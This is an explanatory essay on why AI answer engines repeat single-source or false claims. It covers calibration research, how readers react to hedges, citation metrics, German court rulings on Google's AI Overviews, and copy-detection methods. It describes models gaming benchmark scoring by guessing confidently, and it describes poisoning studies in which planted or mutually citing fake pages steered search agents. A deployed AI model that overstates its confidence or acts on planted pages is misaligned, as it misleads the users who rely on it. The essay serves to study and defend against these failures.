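The words were informative when they appeared, since answers with less certain wording were less accurate. But two-thirds of the Qwen system's answers had none of these words, and about four in ten of those answers were wrong. Readers who take plain wording as a sign of certainty would trust such answers too much.

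Numerical confidence ratings have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the confidence AI agents stated was consistently higher than their success rate. The ratings helped to rank the agents' attempts by likelihood of success, but a stated 90% did not mean a 90% chance of success.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers score models. It compares this scoring to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points more on average by guessing than by leaving the question blank. Most of the main benchmarks for language models work the same way.

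If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score. Developers who train and select models for their scores will therefore end up with a model much like the one that guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

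A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. If it lost three points, the threshold would be 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty, because a few specialized tests for false statements can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

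"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows why models are prone to getting rare facts wrong even before they search for anything. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear there only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern.

The argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much overconfidence they cause. It also fits single-source answers imperfectly, because a model that repeats a page isn't inventing an answer. But a benchmark that checks only the final answer gives no credit for saying that only one page supported it, so developers have little reason to train models to say so.

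### Searching can add false confidence

Searching can make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got wrong both with and without search. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% when they prompted it to search and 95% after they had trained it to search.

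On mathematics problems, letting the model run computer code made it less confident in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. Search still improved accuracy. The trained model got 43% of the factual questions right, compared with 16% without search.

The effect isn't universal. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found that search helped with questions about economics and sport but was often neutral or harmful for politics and science. It also cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions.

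### Training a model to doubt its sources

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how retrieved text affects the confidence of four small models. When they added two irrelevant passages to one that contained the right answer, the models became more confident. When the added passages contradicted the right one, the models judged their answers less accurately, but their average confidence hardly changed.

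The researchers wrote three rules for what a model should do instead. If passages contradict each other, it should fall back on what it learned in training. If some are irrelevant, it should ignore them. If none helps, it should answer from its own knowledge and state its confidence accordingly. They then trained the models to follow these rules:

1. They took questions with known answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write false, loosely related and irrelevant passages for each one.
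2. They gave the model three passages at a time. Some sets mixed a correct passage with a false one, some mixed it with unhelpful ones, and some had no useful passage at all.
3. The model produced several responses to each set. In each, it judged whether every passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.
4. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or ignored the rules. From the rest, they kept the response with the best Brier score for each question.
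5. They trained the model further on about 2,000 of these responses.

Average calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.30 across the four models. When the passages came from a real Wikipedia search, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in three of the four models. This is progress, but Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an error of 0.25 as already unsatisfactory.

The method also leaves out the case that matters most here, because every false passage in the training sets came with a correct one that contradicted it. The models therefore never practised on anything like Germain's post when it was the only page on the subject, and agreement among the passages was always a good sign in training. Falling back on what a model learned in training doesn't help either when the subject is new or too obscure for the model to know about.

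Other methods reward a model directly for stating suitable confidence, but the results depend on the reward. Xuan and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. On one set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, right and wrong answers both score zero when the model states zero confidence, so the model could avoid penalties by giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them. A reward that always scored right answers above wrong ones kept accuracy at 46% but left calibration error at 0.30.

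In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a research agent state its confidence after its last search and again after writing its answer. The earlier estimate was better calibrated. They then trained the agent by treating its confidence as a bet, which it won if the answer was right and lost if it was wrong. This cut average calibration error from 0.52 to 0.18 without reducing accuracy. But this kind of bet doesn't reward complete honesty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the agent gets a higher average reward for stating 90%, the highest confidence the bet counted, than for stating 70%.

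### What readers make of a hedge

Even a well-calibrated model has to express its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically failed to do this, which led people to rely too much on the models' wrong answers.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when it explains an answer. They asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. They also calculated the models' internal confidence from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. This separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.60.

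Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were right. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and they weren't searching the web.

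Participants who can check other sources may benefit more. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Some saw half the answers hedged in the first person (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems"), while others saw a general hedge (such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems").

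People who saw no hedges got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 73%, about the same as the 74% for people who had no AI. People who saw general hedges got 68% right, which wasn't significantly different from 64%. People were also more likely to report searching the web themselves when an answer had a first-person hedge (34% compared with 23%).

### Does hedging make good answers less useful?

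The hedges in that experiment appeared at random, on right and wrong answers alike. They helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution paid off. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues shows the cost when the AI was right:

| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
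| General hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

On these figures, random first-person hedges do more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Oumi found AI Overviews wrong on 9% of difficult factual questions. At that rate, a random first-person hedge would lower readers' accuracy by about two percentage points, and a general one by about nine. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that adding hedges indiscriminately to a fairly accurate system's answers would be a mistake.

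Well-placed hedges can make people less likely to accept wrong statements without making them doubt many correct ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedging only the wrong statements cut people's acceptance of those statements from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on correct ones. When the AI chose what to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on errors, and acceptance of the correct statements it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The samples were small and the differences in this second condition weren't statistically significant, but a drop of that size would be a serious drawback if it were real.

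People may also learn to ignore hedges. They would be right to ignore a hedge that appears on every answer, because it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Google's general warning that AI Overviews can make mistakes has this limitation. It is unclear whether people would also learn to ignore more selective hedges, because Kim and colleagues tested these in a single session and note that repeated use might change how people behave.

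Companies may have their own reason to avoid clear hedges. First-person hedges, which did the most to protect readers, also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. General hedges had no significant effect on willingness to use it.

Readers may also treat a display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Li and Aral's orange highlighting lowered trust in doubtful answers, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relationships an answer described led them to click fewer links and search the web less.

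### Good averages, bad answers

An answer engine can also be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident about obscure subjects. Suppose it states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 80 are right. Its calibration error is zero, even if it got 78 of 90 common questions right and only 2 of 10 obscure ones. Someone who asks an obscure question would then see 80% confidence in an answer that has a 20% chance of being right.

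Xu, Liang and colleagues compared their own method with others, including temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling had the lowest average calibration error of all the methods they tested, at 0.15, but its AUC was 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all its Brier scores were close to 0.25, the score a model would get by stating 50% every time.

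Calibration error varied widely around the average, depending on the question set. It was 0.02 on TriviaQA, whose questions the model answered fairly well. It was 0.26 on SimpleQA, the difficult questions Oumi used, and 0.40 on a set that required the model to combine several facts. Developers who want to know how their system handles single-source claims would need to score those claims separately.

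### Saying that there is only one page

An answer engine may be able to show how certain its answer is by describing its source, without estimating a probability. Guerra and colleagues use the example of a fictional supplement called Ulvexa. Instead of stating "Ulvexa is safe for children," an engine could say "I found only one page about Ulvexa, and I couldn't verify who wrote it. The page says that Ulvexa is safe for children."

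The system is better able to get the second answer's claim right, because it can count the pages it retrieved but has no good way to calculate the chance that an unknown website's claim about a supplement is true. Readers can combine the count with how likely they already thought the supplement claim was. This is the kind of sorting that lowered the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 in the earlier example.

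The alternative also gives the reason for the doubt, which an ordinary hedge leaves readers to guess. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found no information or conflicting information. A few suggested instead that it was avoiding liability, following a rule about medical advice or trying to seem more human. People who believe one of these last three explanations have less reason to check the answer.

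None of these experiments compared the two wordings directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The notice would also appear on many true claims, such as the one about the village hall's roof. It would mislead people if the system had stopped looking after finding one report, as it might with the Euro 2024 final. The system would therefore have to search for other reports before using the notice.

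The notice is also easy to get around. If Ulvexa's seller copied the page to two more websites, a system that only counted pages would stop showing the notice.

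## Does naming the source solve the problem?

An answer engine doesn't have to judge a claim if it gives readers enough information to judge it themselves. Attribution means telling readers which source a claim comes from, either in the sentence itself or in a citation. The sentence "Ulvexa's seller says it is safe for children" would be true even if Ulvexa were dangerous, and parents could decide how far to trust the seller. A link symbol after "Ulvexa is safe for children" also counts as attribution, but most parents wouldn't open the link.

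### What citation scores measure

Researchers usually score attribution with two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. If an answer has four statements and its citations fully support three of them, recall is 75%. If four of the answer's five citations support their statements, precision is 80%.

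Audits of this kind go back to *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which people checked the answers of early answer engines. For Bing Chat, 89.5% of citations supported the statements they were attached to (precision), but only 58.7% of statements were fully supported by their citations (recall). NeevaAI had higher recall (67.6%) but lower precision (72.0%). These products have since changed or closed, so the 2026 audits of AI Overviews give a better idea of current performance.

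Both measures can expose a missing or irrelevant citation, but neither tests whether the cited page is right. For example, an answer might say in three sentences that Germain is the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism, that he won the South Dakota championship, and that several other reporters competed. If each sentence links to Germain's post, the answer scores 100% on both measures. Adding a link to a blog that copied the post would not change either score.

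The measures can even penalize a better answer. Suppose the answer engine adds a fourth sentence: "I found no other report of this championship." That is the most useful sentence in the answer, but no web page supports it, because it describes the search. Recall would fall to 75% unless the auditors exempted such statements. A developer who trained a model to maximize recall would therefore teach it to leave the warning out.

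### Did the model use the page it cites?

A page can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the page to write it. In Ding and colleagues' trust experiment, software looked for pages only after ChatGPT had finished each answer. An auditor would have counted any page that agreed with the answer as a good citation. Agnoli and colleagues suspect that Google's AI Overviews sometimes work similarly. Wallat and colleagues named this practice post-rationalization in 2024 and argued that audits should test what a model relied on as well as what its citations support.

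Researchers can test whether an answer relies on the page it cites by changing the page and seeing whether the answer changes too. For example, they could give a system Al Jazeera's report of the Euro 2024 final with the score altered from 2–1 to 3–1. If the answer still gave the score as 2–1 and cited Al Jazeera, the model must have got the score from somewhere else. The researchers would have to run each version many times, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

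Outsiders can't edit Al Jazeera's page in Google's index, but they can publish their own pages. Before Guerra and colleagues planted their pages, ChatGPT didn't repeat any of the invented claims they tested. The later answers that repeated such claims therefore almost certainly depended on the planted pages.

Single-source answers about new or obscure subjects may therefore do well on a test of reliance, since the model has little other information to use. But the model can use a page, cite it correctly and still be wrong. It is less certain that a model relied on its source when the subject is familiar, as with the well-known products that GPT-4o ranked partly from memory.

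If a system finds a page to cite after writing its answer, a reader who opens that page isn't seeing the evidence behind the answer. The page may still corroborate the claim, but only weakly, because the system was looking for a page that supported it. Suppose the system would find such a page 95% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A reader who was 50% confident in the claim should then be only 54% confident after the system finds one.

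A model can also make the opposite error and rely on a page that doesn't support what it writes. In a case before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, an AI Overview contained an accusation that a publisher had billed customers on the basis of phone calls that never took place. The court found that the accusation clearly came from a law firm's article, which Google had linked. The article was about a different business and never mentioned the publisher. Checking citation precision would have caught the mistake, but a reader could have caught it only by opening the article.

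### Links, lists and wording

Attribution can take several forms, and they differ most for a reader who doesn't click:

| Form | Example | What the reader learns without clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Link after the sentence | "Ulvexa is safe for children", followed by a link symbol | That the system has attached some page to the claim |
| List of sources | The same sentence, with three websites listed beside the answer | The names of some websites, but not which one made the claim |
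| Wording | "Ulvexa's seller states that it is safe for children" | Who made the claim and why they might be biased |

Google's AI Overviews place link symbols within the text and list the relevant pages in a box, with short extracts and sometimes a preview picture. The box is to the right of the answer on a computer and below it on a phone. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, described this layout in a trademark case.

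A list of sources gives readers more information than a link symbol does, but it can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Readers who looked only at the list beside AI Mode's answer about the Voting Rights Act might have credited The Washington Post with arguments that the answer linked only to an Instagram page.

Readers can't easily skip a source that is named in the sentence itself. The source also stays with the claim when somebody reads the answer aloud or pastes it into a message, while a link is often lost. The research on the sleeper effect suggests putting the source before the claim, as in "According to Ulvexa's seller, it is safe for children."

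Readers would probably use information about the source, since participants in Bink and colleagues' snippet experiment paid attention to publishers' names. But the experiment didn't test a phrase such as "one personal blog claims", so it can't show how much difference that phrase would make.

An answer has to name the right source. Google's answer about eating rocks credited geologists at Berkeley when it should have credited the website that carried the joke. Even the right source may not be where the claim began. An answer that attributed bixonimania to "a study in a medical journal" would have been accurate after November 2024, but the study had taken the disease from a hoax.

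A model that receives only a page's text may be unable to name the publisher. It could still write "one website claims", which is less informative but doesn't present the claim as common knowledge.

If every sentence named its source, well-established facts would sound like one outlet's version of events, as in "According to Al Jazeera, Spain beat England." Readers might also learn to ignore attributions, as they may with hedges. Attributions would be more useful if reserved for claims that the system has looked for elsewhere and not found.

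### A Munich court calls the answer Google's own

If an answer makes a damaging claim without attributing it to anyone, the person harmed needs to know whom to hold responsible. The question of responsibility came before several German courts in 2026.

The Munich case concerned two related publishing companies. When someone typed one company's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". In January 2026, an AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. The AI had linked the publishers to other businesses that, according to a sworn statement, they had no connection with.

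The publishers' lawyers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. A search on February 10 had produced similar accusations. Later Overviews instead warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

On May 28, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) granted an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

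German law distinguishes between a party that directly causes an infringement and one that contributes to someone else's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second category in 2018. It reasoned that people need search engines to use the web, and that a search company can't be expected to check every page it lists. A search engine therefore has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation.

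The Munich court decided that this protection didn't extend to the AI Overviews. Google's AI had organized and evaluated the search results in its own words, and Google alone controlled the AI and its algorithms. The court gave most weight to accusations in the Overviews that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have discovered this by comparing the Overviews with the pages, without contacting the people who wrote them. People could also use the web well without AI Overviews, so the reason for protecting search engines was weaker here.

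The court was also concerned about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for a connection that those websites had never made. If Google had to correct only obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

The judgment is narrower than some of the headlines about it. The court did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained twice. It also refused to ban an accusation that appeared in neither Overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. Under German law, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring. Somebody who objected only that an answer's tone implied wide agreement might therefore have trouble bringing a case.

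### Why links were not a defence

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically. It said the links showed users where the information came from, so a reasonable user wouldn't think Google was taking responsibility for it. Its lawyers added at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked pages.

The court accepted that users might be able to check the links, but did not accept that this excused the false statements. It compared an AI Overview to a newspaper headline. German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article corrects it. The Overview also made complete claims and gave readers no reason to doubt them. The court added that the feature would be much less useful than Google maintained if users had to check every link. Its reasoning fits the evidence that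 readers seldom open the links.

Google had better evidence for some of the other accusations, citing customer reviews and forum posts that complained of unanswered letters, missing deliveries and unjustified payment demands. The court replied that reviews by unknown people didn't show that the complaints were true, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them. Google had made the claims its own by writing new statements based on them. Because the claims could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were probably true.

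This part of the ruling matters most for single-source answers. A link to a customer's complaint could raise an answer's citation recall, but the link didn't satisfy the court. It might have helped if the Overview had attributed the complaints to "some customers on review sites", though the court didn't have to consider that wording.

Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and reflect information on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It acknowledged that they can miss context, as ordinary search results can, and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". Google told reporters that it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026), and by June 15 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) was describing the case as on appeal.

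### Quoting a page and rewriting it

The Munich court contrasted AI Overviews with ordinary links and the short extracts below them. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) draws a similar contrast, arguing that an AI that rewrites other people's words exercises editorial discretion, much as a newspaper does.

A featured snippet falls between the two. Google chooses the passage, but the words are the website's. When Google showed the false list of presidents who had been in the Ku Klux Klan, a reader could at least see whose words they were, and anyone with a legal complaint could pursue the site that published them. The Munich case wasn't about featured snippets, so it doesn't settle how much responsibility Google has for the snippets it chooses.

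Copying a passage exactly does not make it true, but it prevents what Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls entity conflation. This happens when a system combines true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a false answer that Google's AI Mode gave about a doctor in Germany. In August 2026, a colleague alerted him to the answer, which appeared when someone searched for his name and *Freistellung*, a release from work duties. According to the answer, his employer had suspended him, a court had convicted him of a crime, and he had been involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter in September.

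The regional court in Aachen then issued an interim injunction banning the false answers. Pfitzer reports that the court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, a legal term for both direct and indirect responsibility. Because the doctor had already told Google about the error, the outcome alone doesn't show that the Aachen court went as far as the Munich court.

### When the answer matches its sources

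Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II ruled in Google's favour. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. It argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google was using the names in its own commercial communication. The court found that Google was only summarizing what other websites had written and providing the technical means to display it. A reasonably attentive user would understand this and wouldn't think Google was selling perfume. The company had also made clear that it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a complaint about someone else's violation.

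The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* disputes the Berlin court's view that Google has no decisive influence over the answers. Google chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answers look. The objection is fair, but the court was deciding who had used a trademark, not who was responsible for a false accusation.

*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the Berlin and Munich rulings needn't conflict. In the Berlin case, every statement had a link to a matching search result, while in the Munich case the AI had added connections, judgments and advice of its own. On this reading, a company takes on more responsibility as its AI's answers move further from their sources.

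A single-source answer that accurately repeats a false accusation would fall between the two cases. The victim could sue the website that made the accusation, so the gap in protection that worried the Munich court would be smaller. But Google would still have repeated the accusation in its own words, as it did with the customer complaints. A court might hold it responsible for that even if it linked to the source correctly.

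### Who can bring a case?

Liability gives companies a reason to check damaging claims about people and businesses, who can sue. Many false answers, such as an AI Overview's recommendation to eat rocks, don't damage anyone's reputation, so companies don't have the same reason to check them.

In an earlier case in Frankfurt, a group of doctors objected to an AI Overview that they thought misdescribed a penis enlargement operation. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, they complained that they were losing visitors because of it, and relied on competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act. Their application failed. A patient who believed the description would have been the more obvious victim, but no such patient was a party to the case.

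People who rely on a false answer sometimes win legal claims. Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that the airline later refused to honour, according to Schneier on Security. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. A 2025 California law, AB 316, rules out a similar defence. According to DLA Piper, companies that develop, modify or use an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether it caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.

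Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, and the airline was the best possible source for those. A parent who gave a child Ulvexa because an answer engine repeated the seller's claim would have a harder case to make, especially if the answer named the seller.

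## Does checking several sources solve the problem?

A parent who reads "Ulvexa's seller says it is safe for children" knows whose claim it is, but not whether anyone else has found it to be true. An answer engine could look for corroboration before it replies, in five steps:

1. Extract the claim and word it so that it can be checked on its own.
2. Search for other pages that support or contradict it.
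3. Trace where each page got its information, and group the pages that share an origin.
4. Weight each group by how reliable its source is.
5. Answer plainly if the evidence clearly favours one side. If it doesn't, qualify the answer, or decline to give one.

Skipping the third step can make the answer worse. Suppose someone asks whether unemployment in a town fell last year, and both answers are equally likely before any evidence. A property developer wrongly claims in a press release that it fell, and four local news sites reprint the release. The national statistics agency correctly reports that it didn't. On questions like this, each news site is right 70% of the time and the agency 90%.

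A page's weight is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), where r is its reliability. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds by each page's likelihood ratio. Each news site has a weight of 0.85, and the agency has a weight of 2.20. The four reprints have a combined weight of 3.39, which exceeds the agency's and makes the false claim seem 77% likely. If the system counts the reprints as one source, their weight is only 0.85 and the claim's estimated probability falls to 21%.

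Better reliability estimates wouldn't easily make up for counting the reprints separately. The agency would have to be accurate about 97% of the time to outweigh all four reprints.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

Database researchers faced this problem long before chatbots, when they tried to combine conflicting data from many websites. TruthFinder, an early method by Xiaoxin Yin and colleagues, rates a website as more trustworthy if its claims are probably true, and a claim as more likely to be true if trustworthy websites state it. It updates the two ratings in turn until they stabilize. To allow for copying, it reduces the influence of every website by the same factor, whether or not the website copies.

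*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to estimate which websites copy from others. Two websites that give the same correct answer may have found it independently, but there are usually many possible wrong answers, so two that make the same mistake probably share a source.

Suppose two websites each get 20% of their facts wrong, every fact has 100 possible wrong answers, and a website that copies takes 80% of its entries from the other. Under the paper's formulas, each correct answer the websites share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by only 1.2, each shared mistake multiplies those odds by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by five. If the initial chance of copying was 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%.

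Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires detecting copying, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth copied the third, with some errors. A simple vote gets the employers of three researchers wrong.

At first, the algorithm gives an 87% probability that one of the first two sources copied the other, because they agree on three answers. Once it has provisionally decided which answers are right, that probability falls to 18%, because all the answers the two share are correct. The probabilities of copying among the other three sources stay above 95%. The algorithm then gets four of the five researchers right, and all five when it also weights the sources by accuracy. TruthFinder accepts every answer from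 the copied source.

The researchers also tested their methods on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote got 71 books right. Adding copy detection raised this to 83, and the full method, which also considered accuracy and similar spellings, got 89. TruthFinder also got 83, so detecting copies was not the only way to improve on a vote. Being copied was a poor sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was just 58% accurate.

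In simulations, 1,000 websites that exactly copied one false source couldn't overturn any fact that 25 ordinary websites had established. But when the copying was less exact, as few as four websites could overturn one.

An answer engine would struggle to apply this method to ordinary web pages. The bookstores listed many of the same books, so the algorithm had plenty of answers to compare. Two pages about Ulvexa may share only one claim, and if the system already knew that claim was false, it wouldn't need to know who copied it.

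### Reprints and rewrites

Copied news articles are easier to spot because they often share wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017–2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only about 28% of the collection and must have missed many matching articles.

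They then classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news-agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated articles, eight reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages. Most of this copying is ordinary business and involves no deception.

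Text matching works only when the wording stays similar. The detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. It also missed every rewrite by two other models.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which measures how many of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article are missing from an earlier one. The test caught 91% of the first model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 articles that shared a source in the ordinary way, because journalists who rework a press release or agency story usually add details. Articles that the test groups together are probably copies, but those it leaves apart may still share a source.

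Language models can't be relied on to distinguish independent reports from reprints of the same story. Researchers gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. In a third version, a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one story.

| Model | False claims accepted: one report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note |
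|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that used the note correctly would treat three reprints like one report, so the last column should match the first. The two small models, Llama and phi4, seem to have ignored the note. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted most false claims based on one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

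Removing the copies before giving the reports to the model worked better. In a test with 15,084 real articles, some with inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when given every report. When given only the earliest report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of false claims spread by exact copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites, and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Removing the copies also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

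Hiding the copies works only for a model that does not readily accept a single report. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of single reports, so the method could do little to protect it. It also fails when several websites agree to publish the same false claim but write separate articles, a problem that Metales and colleagues call unsolved.

### Reading the pages separately

Some systems read each page on its own before combining the answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MADAM-RAG. A separate copy of the language model reads each page and answers the question from that page alone. Another model summarizes the answers and sends the summary back to the copies, which can then defend or revise their answers.

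In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998. A good answer includes the first two dates with the person each refers to, and leaves out the third. Reading the pages separately makes it less likely that the professor, who appears on only one page, will be overlooked among pages about the athlete.

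MADAM-RAG beat other methods by up to 11.4 percentage points on ambiguous questions and 15.8 points on questions with misinformation. Wang and colleagues also built a harder test of 500 questions that combined ambiguity, false pages and irrelevant pages. The best ordinary system scored 32.6 out of 100. They all did worse as the number of pages supporting each answer became more unequal, and MADAM-RAG reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

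Even the harder test somewhat favored systems that follow the majority, because pages with a correct answer outnumbered false and irrelevant pages by more than two to one on average. In the unemployment example, MADAM-RAG would have four copies of the model arguing for the developer's claim and one for the agency's. The design gives the model that combines their answers no indication that the four pages came from one press release.

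Another system, Astute RAG, sorts pages into groups that agree or conflict and also uses what the model learned in training. *Architecture Matters*, a 2026 comparison of such systems, describes it as effective against organic misinformation (false claims that nobody planted to fool the system). But training is little help on new or obscure subjects.

Other systems use the fourth step and give reliable sources more weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a weighted vote, which becomes an ordinary majority vote if every source has the same weight. Getting the weights is hard because it usually means paying people to check each source's claims.

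*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* avoids that work by assigning a fixed value to each type of source. For health questions, it multiplies a page's relevance to the query by 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news outlets, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-written text. These values are assumptions, and the paper doesn't claim they are the best ones. On this scale, a blog post must be nearly twice as relevant to the query as a journal article to rank equally with it.

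The journal article that mentioned bixonimania would have received the highest value, even though the disease came from a hoax. The values also affect only the order of the pages, so if Germain's post is the only page about hot-dog-eating journalists, it still ranks first after its score is multiplied by 0.50.

### Models that trust fake agreement

People who want to promote a product can publish several pages that seem to confirm each other. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models respond to fake material in search results. The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology whose answers might recommend a product or service. Each model answered every question once with ordinary search results and six times with different kinds of fake material mixed in, for 308 cases per model. An attempt succeeded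 if the model recommended what the fake material promoted.

| Fake material in the search results | Average success |
|---|---|
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% |
| Several sources that agree | 24.8% |
| Several sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

The other three kinds didn't rely on authority or agreement, and each succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. Across all six kinds, success ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

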